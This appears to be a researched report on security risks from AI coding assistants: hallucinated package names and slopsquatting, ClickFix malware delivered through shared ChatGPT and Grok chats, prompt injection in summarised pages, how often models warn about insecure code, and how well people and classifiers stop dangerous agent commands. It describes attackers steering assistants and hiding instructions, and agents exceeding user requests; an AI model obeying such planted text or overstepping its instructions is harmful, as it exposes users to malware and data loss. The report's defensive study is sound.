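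Of 2.23 million package mentions, 440,445 (19.7%) referred to invented packages, with 205,474 different names. An attacker can exploit a name only if the model produces it again, so the researchers repeated 500 prompts that had led to an invented package ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Attackers can find the recurring names in the same way.

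In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The figures below are from the paper's November 2026 version, which checked the package names against the live registries and lowered the original rates by about a fifth.

| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16, from 2023–2024 | 5, from 2025–2026 |
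| Answers | 576,000 | 199,840 |
| Invented share of package mentions | 5.2% for commercial models, 21.7% for open ones | 3.6–5.0% |
| Python only | 15.8% on average | 4.4–6.0% |
| JavaScript only | 21.3% on average | 1.7–2.9% |

Most of the improvement is in open models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the newer test, had a rate of 4.8%, close to the commercial ones. The best commercial models barely improved on the 3.6% that GPT-4 Turbo reached in the older study. Small differences between the studies mean little, because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines instead of asking the models to list packages. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make their rates misleadingly low.

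Between 2.2% and 3.4% of responses from the five newer models contained at least one invented package. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the rate for the strongest models is unknown.

Smaller models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, including some very small ones, invented about 25% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, which gives a model relevant reference material along with the question, reduced this to 11.5%. Park found in 2025 that coding agents invented roughly half as many packages as models without tools, and that live web searches reduced the number further. None of these methods eliminated the problem, and an assistant that answers from memory doesn't use them.

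### Two harmless demonstrations

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that models repeatedly recommended installing a nonexistent Python package called `huggingface-cli`. A real tool has that name, but the package that contains it is called something else. In December 2023, Lanyado registered the unused name and uploaded an empty package. He reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it received more than 30,000 "authentic downloads" in three months. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) reports that by February 2024, the installation instructions for one of Alibaba's research projects named the empty package instead of the real one.

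The experiment shows that a stranger could have placed code on many computers, but not how many of the downloads began with an AI suggestion. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 downloads and calls their cause unclear. Someone who knew the real tool could have guessed the wrong package name without any AI. Anyone who followed Alibaba's instructions also added to the count, whether or not they used an assistant.

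In the second case, people copied a model's mistake, the name `react-codeshift`, which blends two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Eriksen traced the name to October 17, 2025, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. On that day, somebody added 47 model-written "skills" (instruction files for AI agents) to a project on GitHub, and at least two of them included instructions to run the nonexistent tool.

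By the time Eriksen registered the name on January 14, 2026, it appeared in 237 GitHub repositories. Almost all were direct copies of the original project, and one user had put the file in more than 30 of their own repositories. Anyone who ran the command before January would have seen an error, but the instruction stayed in the files and appeared in a Japanese translation.

Eriksen's package was a harmless placeholder. It had about 74 downloads on the first day and between one and four a day after that. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files, which is plausible, but a download by a curious person would be counted the same way.

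Models invent the names of skills too. For *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), researchers published a harmless skill under one of these invented names and told an agent in a sandbox to install it. The agent searched GitHub, found the researchers' version and installed it.

### What download counts measure

A registry's download count is much larger than the number of people who chose to install a package. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the registry counts every delivery of a package file. The total includes downloads by automated build servers, mirrors (other servers that keep a copy of the registry) and robots that download every package for analysis. Eriksen estimates that a package nobody wants gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, so the 74 for `react-codeshift` were probably all automatic.

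For *Download pumping*, the security company Tenable repeatedly published new versions of test packages that nobody used. Each new version drew 136 to 158 downloads on average, depending on the package. Tenable also generated 17,000 downloads in about an hour by repeatedly requesting the same file from an office laptop.

Attackers can make a package look popular by publishing many versions of it, which raises its download count. One malicious npm package reached about 50,000 downloads after its publishers had released 724 versions. A high download count is therefore poor evidence of how many people an attacker has deceived, and a poor reason to trust a package.

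Lanyado tried to correct for automatic downloads by registering a second package under a meaningless name and counting its downloads. The count helps estimate scanner traffic, but it can't account for a build server that reinstalls `huggingface-cli` every time it runs.

### Real packages under plausible names

PhantomRaven, a set of npm packages that Koi Security described in October 2025, is harder to classify because either a model or a forgetful developer might produce the packages' names. One was `unused-imports`, in place of the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. During installation, the packages silently collected developers' email addresses and details of their computers and build systems. The first wave had more than 86,000 downloads, and *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026) later identified 88 more packages.

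In March 2026, the packages' author told Misal and Raj that the aim was to show companies they were vulnerable. The packages do not appear to have taken any passwords or keys. But they carried no notice that they were part of an experiment, and the author kept changing account names, which researchers don't normally do. Whatever the motive, the packages took information from people who had not agreed to it. It is unclear how many of them had followed an AI suggestion. Durnas sees a pattern consistent with slopsquatting but concedes that nobody can prove what the names were meant to exploit.

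Churilov looked for registrations more systematically and found that 25 of 2,282 names invented by the five models had an owner about six months later. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect 22 of the others, so more of them may have contained malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past.

Churilov had also accidentally published the list of 104 shared names, which attackers could have used as targets. Only one of the names was registered in that time, and its package was empty. The comparison was too small to detect any but a large effect, though it gives no sign that attackers rushed to exploit the list.

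None of these cases identifies a developer whom an assistant sent to real malware. Such infections could easily go unnoticed, because a registry's records don't show why someone installs a package. Larson told The Register that counting the installations caused by invented names is probably impossible unless AI companies share more data.

### How ClickFix works

ClickFix is a fraud that has infected people's computers by persuading them to paste in a harmful command. According to Microsoft, a web page usually shows a fake problem, such as a failed download, a software update or a test to prove that the visitor is human. The page then displays instructions to fix it by copying a command into the terminal. The command downloads and runs malware.

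When someone downloads an app normally, macOS checks its signature and whether Apple has scanned it for malware. A pasted command can avoid some of these checks because the victim doesn't open the malware as an app. The victim sees a short instruction and a one-line command, often scrambled to hide the address it contacts.

### Malware in a shared AI conversation

In December 2025, a Mac user searched Google for a way to clear disk space. Two of the top results led to conversations with ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's assistant. Both were on the companies' real websites, because these assistants let users publish chats as web pages. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* reconstructs what happened next.

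The user opened the ChatGPT conversation and found numbered steps, a command, and assurances that it was safe and would not touch personal data. They ran the command unchanged. It prompted for the "System Password" in plain text, without the usual macOS password window, and used the password to gain administrator rights. It then installed Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), which steals saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

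Checking the website's address would not have helped, because it really was ChatGPT's. macOS showed no warning when the command ran. Huntress, which sells security monitoring, did receive an alert, but it was for data leaving the computer, so the malware was already running. The unusual password request was probably the user's last chance to notice the attack, but such requests aren't surprising during system maintenance.

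Huntress found similar results for several other searches about freeing space on a Mac, but it describes only one infection in detail, and the number of victims is unknown.

Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) describes a variant that began with a paid search ad for Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The ad linked to a shared ChatGPT conversation made to look like an installation guide, and the command in the guide also installed AMOS. According to Kaspersky, the attackers had steered ChatGPT into writing the guide and then removed the earlier part of the conversation. The only clue on the page was a line above the chat: "This is a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous".

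In both of the campaigns Huntress and Kaspersky describe, the victim pasted a command that fetched malware. Huntress doesn't count its case as ClickFix, while Kaspersky calls the same trick a variation of ClickFix.

The victims had read a stranger's conversation, which the stranger had arranged for them to find, rather than an answer to their own question. Kaspersky suggests pasting a doubtful command into a chatbot and asking whether it is dangerous, which can work because the attacker doesn't control the new conversation. In Kaspersky's example, ChatGPT responded that following the instructions was unsafe. One example doesn't show how reliable this check is, and a chatbot may be unable to inspect the program that a command would download.

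### Pages that hide from scanners

By August 2026, Microsoft had linked more than 250 web addresses to one ClickFix campaign against Mac users. The pages offered a fake download with a forged "Verified Publisher" badge and a button for copying a command. At first the command was in the pages' source code, where automated scanners could find it.

The attackers then added a check on each visitor. The page now collects details such as the browser, screen size and graphics hardware, which their server uses to decide what to show. A visitor who appears to be using a real Mac gets the fake download. A scanner or a Windows user may get a blank page or a harmless-looking one, such as a site for a freight company.

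A security service, or a colleague who opens the link on a different kind of computer, may therefore find nothing wrong with the address. A check at the moment of pasting doesn't depend on what the page shows to others. Since macOS 26.4, Apple's Terminal has displayed a warning when someone pastes a potentially malicious command.

### Planted text in a summary

An attacker can also reach people who never open the attacker's page. When someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page or search for a solution, the model receives the page's text along with the request. Models can't always separate the two, so whoever wrote the page can influence the answer.

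The simplest way for an attacker to get a model to recommend a malicious package or command is to publish false claims that the model repeats. The attacker might describe a malicious package as stable and widely used, for example. The other way, known as prompt injection, is to write instructions for the model, such as telling it to recommend a particular command as the solution. The attacker can hide these instructions from human readers, for instance by making the text invisible.

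Either way, the person sees an answer in the assistant's usual tone. As with Amazon's outdated wiki, the answer may leave out details that would make a reader of the original page suspicious.

Aboukhadijeh told The Register about a real example from January 2025, when Google's AI Overview, which answers searches with generated text, suggested a malicious npm package named to imitate a legitimate one. He said that such summaries often repeat a package's own description without question. The Register doesn't mention any hidden instructions, or anyone who installed the package because of the summary. Hu and colleagues did hide instructions in project files, but they were testing agents in a sandbox.

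## Do warnings about insecure code change what developers use?

A warning can help only if the assistant gives one and the developer acts on it. In tests of models from 2024, assistants usually answered the question without mentioning that the code in it was insecure. In another study, about a third of the freelancers who were told that an assistant's suggestion was insecure used it anyway.

### How often assistants point out a flaw

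In *Do LLMs consider security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) gave three models 300 real Stack Overflow questions. Each contained insecure Python or JavaScript code, but the person asking wanted help with something else and had not mentioned security. For half the questions, someone had pointed out the security problem in a comment or answer, which the models might have seen in training. For the other half, nobody had pointed it out, and the researchers renamed variables and restructured the code so that the models could not rely on memory.

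Three of the researchers then read all 900 answers and counted how many contained a warning about the flaw.

| Model | Someone had pointed out the flaw | Nobody had, and the code was altered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 17% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 28% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 12% |

In one question, a script that saved web addresses to a file added `%0A` to each line. The script also contained the setting `verify=False`, which turns off the check on a server's certificate, much as the empty trust manager did in Android apps. All three models fixed the stray characters, but none mentioned the certificate check. The developer would have had a working script and no reason to look at that setting again.

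Sajadi and colleagues attribute the gap between the two columns to the models' reliance on training data. That is plausible, but the second set of questions also contained a wider variety of flaws, and flaws that no human had mentioned may be harder to see.

The models were best at noticing exposed secrets. On average, they gave a warning in 31% of cases where a program wrote sensitive information to a log, and in 30% of cases where the code contained a password or encryption key. They did so in only 11% of cases where a user could exhaust the program's resources. They almost never noticed code that let a user reach files outside the intended folder, a mistake most of Perry's participants made, but few questions contained it.

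When the models did warn, they usually explained more than people had. Between 91% and 95% of their warnings gave the cause of the flaw, compared with 82% of human warnings. Many of the human warnings were short comments, such as one telling the reader to look up SQL injection (an attack where someone types a database command instead of a name). GPT-4's answer to the same question included a corrected version of the code. Both the models and people explained what an attacker could do less often than they explained the cause.

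The study doesn't show whether people or models warn more often, because the researchers fixed the human rate in advance. They chose the first 150 questions because someone had warned about the flaw and the other 150 because nobody had. The study also couldn't measure false alarms, because every question contained code that a scanning tool had marked as insecure. A model that added a security warning to every answer would have scored 100%, but its users would probably soon have stopped reading the warnings.

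Adding a short request for security to the prompt helped somewhat. The researchers took 50 questions where no model had warned of a flaw, added "Address security vulnerabilities" to each, and gave them to GPT-4. It warned about 19 of the 25 flaws that people had pointed out on the site, but only 6 of the other 25. The security reviews that Mousavi and colleagues requested from Copilot were similarly uneven.

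Adding the scanner's description of each flaw raised the total to 44 of 50, but the model then only had to pass on the scanner's findings, not find the flaws itself. In four of the 50 answers, it addressed the security problem but did not answer the question. A developer who asks about a duplicate database entry and gets only a warning about passwords is unlikely to welcome the next warning.

All three models are more than two years old. Newer ones may well warn more often, though the agents that Hu and colleagues tested often missed dangers in the projects they worked on.

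Sajadi and colleagues' test also used code supplied by the user. An assistant may be less likely to warn about insecure code that it suggested itself, since a model that recognised the problem could have written something safer.

The researchers began with real conversations that developers had shared publicly by October 2023. Security came up in 102 of the technical conversations, and ChatGPT raised it first in 69 of those. Many of its remarks were general, such as a reminder to keep privacy and security in mind, which gives a developer nothing specific to change. Only 14 of the 69 users took up the subject. After ChatGPT warned one of them about SQL injection, the user asked it to rewrite the code and got a safer version. Others may have acted on the advice without replying, so 14 is the minimum number who paid attention to it.

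### What it means that 32% used a weak method after a warning

In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) controlled both the suggestion and the warning to find out how developers respond to warnings. Each of 76 freelance developers completed a password storage task online under one of four conditions. In three of the conditions, they had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5.

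MD5 is an old hash function, so fast that someone who steals the database can try a huge number of passwords. Running it once without a salt would earn one point on the seven-point scale that Yardim and colleagues used for password storage, because it hashes the password but produces a result that is too short. But an MD5 hash looks as unreadable as a good one to a developer who checks only the output.

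The study tried three ways of steering developers away from MD5:

- security prompts, which draw attention to security in general
- warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure
- password storage guidelines from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, and NIST, the US standards agency

A warning identifies the suggestion as the problem. A prompt leaves the developer to work out what is wrong, and guidelines describe good password storage but leave the developer to compare the suggestion with them.

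All three improved security awareness, but 32% of the developers notified that the recommendation was insecure still accepted a weak implementation. They mistakenly thought it was secure, and many said they were confident in their choice.

Their confidence suggests that they weren't knowingly taking a risk to save time. They either didn't take in the warning or weren't convinced by it. In Lit's laptop experiment, by contrast, the participants who followed advice they distrusted did so because they didn't know what else to do. Clearer wording might help people who misunderstood a warning, but it would do little for someone who has no alternative.

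We can't tell from the 32% figure how well the warning worked, because we don't know how many developers would have used MD5 without it. If 90% would have, the warning put off nearly two-thirds of them, but if only 35% would have, it had almost no effect. Oh's developers, who got no warnings, took insecure suggestions from a code-generation tool in 83% of cases. This makes a high rate of MD5 use without a warning plausible, but the tasks and the people were different, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the warning's effect.

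Some of the other 68% may also have stored passwords unsafely, because a developer can reject MD5 and still choose another fast hash function. With 76 people spread over four conditions, a few different decisions would change the percentage noticeably.

### Warnings that appear while someone is working

Other researchers have built warnings into the tools and websites that developers use. In an experiment reported in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues altered PyCrypto, a Python library for encryption, to print a message whenever a program used one of its weak methods. The message named the problem in red, gave the line of code responsible and described what could happen to the data. It also offered a secure replacement, explained how to switch the warning off and linked to further reading.

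The developers saw this message when they ran their code. Most people test code by running it, so the warning appeared just as they were checking the result, when working but insecure code would otherwise have looked finished. A warning at that point would be too late for a destructive command.

The researchers randomly assigned developers to the ordinary library or the altered one. The 53 people in the final analysis averaged almost 16 years' experience. They had to create and store an encryption key and encrypt a text. Of the 11 solutions that triggered a warning, developers made eight secure. They ignored the warning for two of the others and tried to suppress it for the third. In the other group, 22 solutions would have triggered the same warning, and only one became secure.

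This is the clearest evidence that a warning can change what developers use, because the study had a comparison group and the difference was large. But it rests on 11 solutions, and many people dropped out, including five who had seen a warning. Even if all five had kept their insecure code, about half the warnings would have worked, still far more than one in 22. The participants also had a reason to care about security, because the instructions described an app for people collecting sensitive information in dangerous places.

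Half of the insecure solutions written with the altered library triggered no message, for instance because the developer had used a part of the library that the researchers had written no warning for. Across both tasks, 51% of the solutions in this group were secure, compared with 27% in the other group. This smaller gap is a better guide to what a project would gain from such a library than the eight successes out of 11.

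All the developers who saw a warning during the encryption task correctly judged the security of their final code, compared with only 66% of those who made similar mistakes in the group without warnings. On the key storage task, however, the group without warnings judged its code more accurately, so the study doesn't show that warnings correct overconfidence.

Gorski and colleagues based their design mainly on advice about warnings for ordinary computer users. *Listen to Developers* (2020) criticised this approach for leaving out developers' views, and set out to redesign the messages with developers.

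A warning can also appear earlier, when someone copies the code. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tested this on a modified version of Stack Overflow. They trained a neural network to recognise insecure encryption code and used it to add "nudges", which steer people without forbidding anything. Insecure snippets carried a warning and links to safer ones. Snippets without known problems appeared in a green box. If someone copied an insecure snippet, the rest of the page blurred, leaving the warning as a reminder.

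The 27 participants, mostly students, had an hour for five small tasks and could search only Stack Overflow. Sixteen saw the nudges. In the task of creating an encryption key, 85% of this group's solutions were secure, compared with 40% in the group without nudges. In the task of making an app accept only the right server's certificate, the figures were 77% and 33%. This second task involved the trust manager, the main problem in Fischer's app study.

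The nudges made little difference to the choice of encryption method, where most people in both groups did well. On the other two tasks, fewer than half of the solutions were secure even with nudges, and the improvement was not statistically significant. One of these tasks was to choose a safe version of the protocol for secure connections. Everyone in the nudged group who got it wrong had copied a snippet clearly marked as insecure.

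Both groups copied insecure code at the same rate, about 27 times for every 100 times they copied secure code. People in the group without nudges then tended to paste the insecure code into their solution, while those who saw the nudges often dropped it and looked for something else. Fischer and colleagues attribute most of this effect to the reminder shown when people copied code, since the warnings already on the page had not stopped them from copying. This is a reasonable inference, but everyone in the nudged group received all the nudges, so the experiment could not separate the reminder's effect from that of the others.

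### Three tools on GitHub

Participants in laboratory studies know that somebody will look at their code. GitHub allows a test under ordinary conditions because it introduced three security tools at different times. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* (Fischer, Höbenreich and Grossklags, 2023) examined the tools' effects in 51,097 code projects.

The first two tools check the packages a project depends on for known vulnerabilities. The third, code scanning, searches the project's own code.

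| Tool | What the developer has to do | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Security alerts, November 2017 | Find and install the fixed version named in the alert | 149% more updates of vulnerable packages (55% to 243%) |
| Automatic updates, May 2019 | Approve a change that the tool has prepared | A further 32% more (34% fewer to 97% more) |
| Code scanning, September 2020 | Write the fix | 2% fewer flaws of one common type in JavaScript (1% to 4%) |

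GitHub did not introduce the tools as an experiment, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without them. For the alerts, they used changes to packages with no known vulnerabilities to gauge how active developers were. Their model predicted 1,126 updates of vulnerable packages without the alerts, and they counted 2,806 in the period after the alerts began. Another change at the same time could have contributed, but it would have had to affect vulnerable packages and not the others.

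The alerts did more to prompt repairs than to stop developers from adding vulnerable packages. Developers added only about 13% fewer of these packages to their projects than the model predicted, which suggests that most relied on GitHub to notify them afterwards. The number of updates also declined slightly before the second tool arrived, so the effect may have been wearing off.

The table fits the idea that a warning works better when it comes with a ready replacement, but its figures are not comparable. Alerts named the version to install and had a large effect, automatic updates prepared the whole change and added to that effect, and code scanning offered no quick fix and had little effect. However, the 149% is an increase in how often developers made repairs, starting from a low level, while the 2% is a reduction in all the flaws of one type that projects had accumulated over the years.

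The work required also differed. Installing a fixed package often means changing a version number, whereas repairing a flaw in your own code requires understanding it first. GitHub turned the alerts on by default, but users had to activate scanning themselves and then click through several pages to see the results. Scanning did include advice on how to fix each flaw, but users had to click a button whose label didn't indicate this. About two-thirds of the projects with flaws showed no improvement, and some got worse.

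The comparison between alerts and automatic updates is the closest to a fair test, because both tools dealt with the same problem but only automatic updates prepared the change. Fischer and colleagues report the encouraging estimate of 32% as statistically significant, but the interval in the table runs from a clear decrease to a near doubling, so the data are as consistent with no effect as with a large one. The estimate also includes projects whose owners never switched on automatic updates, which would hide some of the benefit for those who did.

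Results for individual flaws in Python code give a little more support to the idea that developers make easy repairs. One flaw, which developers can fix by listing permitted web domains, fell by about 18% in the first 200 days and stayed down. Another, which requires correcting a complicated search pattern, fell by 44% at first but later returned to its old level.

Code scanning had the smallest effect of the three tools, but it is the only one that could find an insecure pasted snippet, because the other two check only a project's packages.

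### What people did with the safer version

None of these studies gave some people only a warning and others the same warning with safer replacement code. The evidence that a replacement helps is therefore indirect, and the best of it is what people did with the safer code they were offered.

In the PyCrypto experiment, only three of the eight successful repairs used the suggested code unchanged. The other five developers switched to the recommended encryption algorithm but used it in a different mode that was also secure. Two of them seem to have had trouble getting the suggested code to run. Most of these eight developers may have needed only the name of a better method, which a warning could give in a few words. Gorski and colleagues included code in their warnings wherever they could, so they cannot tell how many developers would have managed with the name alone.

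The Stack Overflow experiment fits the claim less well. Its list of safer snippets was the least effective nudge. Participants clicked on a suggested link only 22 times, and these clicks accounted for about 10% of their visits to posts with secure code. They copied code from the suggested posts eight times and pasted it four times. The researchers found a secure snippet for the same purpose for more than 99% of the insecure ones on the site, so a lack of alternatives doesn't explain the low use. Most participants had also noticed the list, since 87% remembered it afterwards.

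Using the list took participants more work than a finished fix would have. They had to open another post, read it and adapt its code, and could just as easily run a new search. Most of the secure code they used came from posts they had found in other ways, where the green box may have reassured them. The experiment is evidence against offering a list of links, but it is less informative about offering a replacement that fits straight into the developer's own code.

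A replacement snippet can also be insecure. One of the less successful tasks was to create an initialisation vector, a random starting value that keeps identical messages from looking identical once encrypted. Four of the insecure solutions came from snippets that the system had wrongly marked as free of common problems. People who trust a label enough to drop a bad snippet will also trust a label that is wrong. Other participants combined parts of two secure snippets into insecure code.

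A replacement also has to work on the developer's machine. One of Yardim's students had to give up on bcrypt code because it didn't work. If a safer version fails with an error while the original runs, a developer in a hurry has a strong reason to go back to the original.

The evidence favours telling developers what to use instead and making that option as easy to run as the insecure one, but it does not show how much of the benefit comes from offering the alternative. A direct test would give developers the same insecure suggestion with no warning, a warning alone, a warning that names a better method, or a warning with working secure code, and then check the security of the code they submit.

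An AI assistant writes the first version of the code, so if it can recognise that MD5 needs a warning, it can usually leave MD5 out and suggest bcrypt. Stack Overflow's nudges, by contrast, applied to posts that other people had written, and PyCrypto's warnings could appear only after a developer had chosen a method. Yardim and colleagues' freelancers received security instructions before writing any code, and the strong effect of those instructions is a further reason to address security before an insecure version exists.

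## Do people stop a dangerous command when a prompt asks them?

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, about one person in seven stopped a dangerous command when a prompt asked them. Two smaller experiments found rates of 45% and 60%, but their participants saw bad requests much more often.

A warning about insecure code appears only when a tool has found a problem. A permission prompt also appears before harmless actions, so the person has to spot the rare dangerous one.

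### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about how they handled permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that checks actions in auto mode.

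The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 and the tester alone stopped 6, and the other figures follow from these.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

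The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier wrongly allowed, or about 5%. Together, the two checks would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic does not say how many testers got that far or whether the command's timing was random. If the people who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, some of the drop is due to who they were rather than fatigue. Even early on, about five in six testers approved the command, so long sessions can't be the main reason testers stopped so few overall.

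### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code, used this result to justify making auto mode the default, and decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous. Chance is a minor concern with so many testers, and the 95% interval is about 12% to 16%. The choice of commands matters more, because a different set could have been harder for the classifier or easier for people. The classifier missed 11% of these commands, compared with 17% in Anthropic's small test of real actions in March, but the company has changed the classifier since then.

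The experiment compares the classifier only with people who click through prompts without studying them. In March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

The testers were not working on their own systems either, so they had little to lose. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people oversee an AI more or less closely depending on the stakes and the time available. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, and about 82% of the 107 who answered questions about permissions were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who thought the files were disposable could reasonably have approved deleting them. The same person would probably stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands on a live server, though nobody has measured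 how many more.

Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result could mean either that one tester in seven reads every prompt or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. A company could find careful reviewers and give them the risky work only in the first case. Planting several commands per session could have distinguished the two cases, but might have made the testers suspicious.

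### Where people stopped more

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 unpaid volunteers each review 12 requests from an AI agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one of these, the user had said an auditor should receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file it had built from the raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

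| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests stopped | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The description and the action's exact details | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |

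Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is uncertain whether rearranging the same facts helped, because the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Better prompts also took about twice as long to answer and led people to reject slightly more legitimate requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these unrequested actions. Nearly all of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which does no obvious harm, but 22 of the 34 refused to let it permanently delete an old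 work timesheet.

For another group in Yan's study, a model automatically approved eight of the harmless actions, so each person saw ten prompts instead of 18. This group blocked 54% of the excessive actions. Seeing fewer prompts did not make people stricter, although even 18 is few compared with the number in a long coding session.

People in these two studies probably stopped bad requests more often than Anthropic's testers because they saw so many of them. Catching one gives a person a reason to read the next prompt closely. Yan's prompts also described each action in everyday language, whereas someone reading a shell command has to work out what it does. Anthropic's experiment is the most realistic of the three in one respect, because dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work.

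### Why developers reject plans but approve commands

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests also measuring how long people take, because attention may be fading if review times fall while the approval rate stays the same. Anthropic gives no review times, but in its experiment the right answer to the planted prompt was always no, so any approval was a mistake.

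The same users reject 39% of plans. They may reject plans more often than single commands partly because plans are wrong more often. Developers can also reject a plan just to change one step, before the agent has done any work. A plan is written in ordinary language and comes at a natural pause, whereas a permission prompt interrupts work the developer wants to finish. One of Salerno's interviewees said that reviewing every request defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

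Plans also let developers check for the problems they seem to care about most. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers can often spot the first two problems in a plan, but rarely in a single command.

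Developers' accounts of their own habits are more reassuring than the experiment's results. In Salerno's survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. However, someone who clicks by reflex won't notice that a request involves a deletion, and so won't look at it more closely.

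Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make people careful about commands. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of agent action, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not significant. But people who inspected the line-by-line record of code changes less often approved destructive commands without close review.

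People who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. These rates are self-reported, so the true ones may be higher.

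### What older research found about repeated warnings

Habituation is the decline in attention to a warning as a person sees it repeatedly. Researchers studied it in browser and security warnings long before coding agents existed. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

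The best evidence on behaviour comes from Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They set up an Android app store and asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and the students had passed a quiz on these permissions.

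At first, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. Three weeks later, those who always saw the same design rejected 55%, while those who saw warnings with varying colours, symbols or animation still rejected 76%. Students were more likely to reject a risky app after at least a day without warnings. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so habituation doesn't require dozens of prompts in a row.

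Vance and colleagues also review earlier studies, one of which closely resembles Anthropic's experiment. In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same message repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its text, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. A follow-up found that showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. In a 2007 study, people ignored fewer warnings in risky situations when the buttons kept changing places.

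Habituation could therefore account for the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers, but it explains less well why the initial rate was only 17%. Vance's students started at 87% because they knew exactly which four permissions to reject and risked losing course credit if they ignored them. The testers had no such list. Some may already have been used to permission prompts from other work, while others may have read the command without seeing the danger. Changing a prompt's appearance can help only the first group.

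### Apple's alert for pasted commands

In March 2026, Apple added an alert to the Mac's Terminal app in macOS 26.4 to stop scams such as ClickFix. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* describes two forms. The first says "Possible malware, Paste blocked" and has a "Paste Anyway" button. The second appears when macOS detects known malware in a command or script and blocks it.

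According to Apple, the first form appears when someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal pastes a command from somewhere like a website, a chat agent or an email. Apple gives no exact rules. A GitHub user, acodega, in *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, lists five conditions, all of which must hold:

- the text came from one of 74 apps, mainly browsers, email and messaging apps
- the owner set up the Mac more than 24 hours ago
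- the Mac has no developer tools on it
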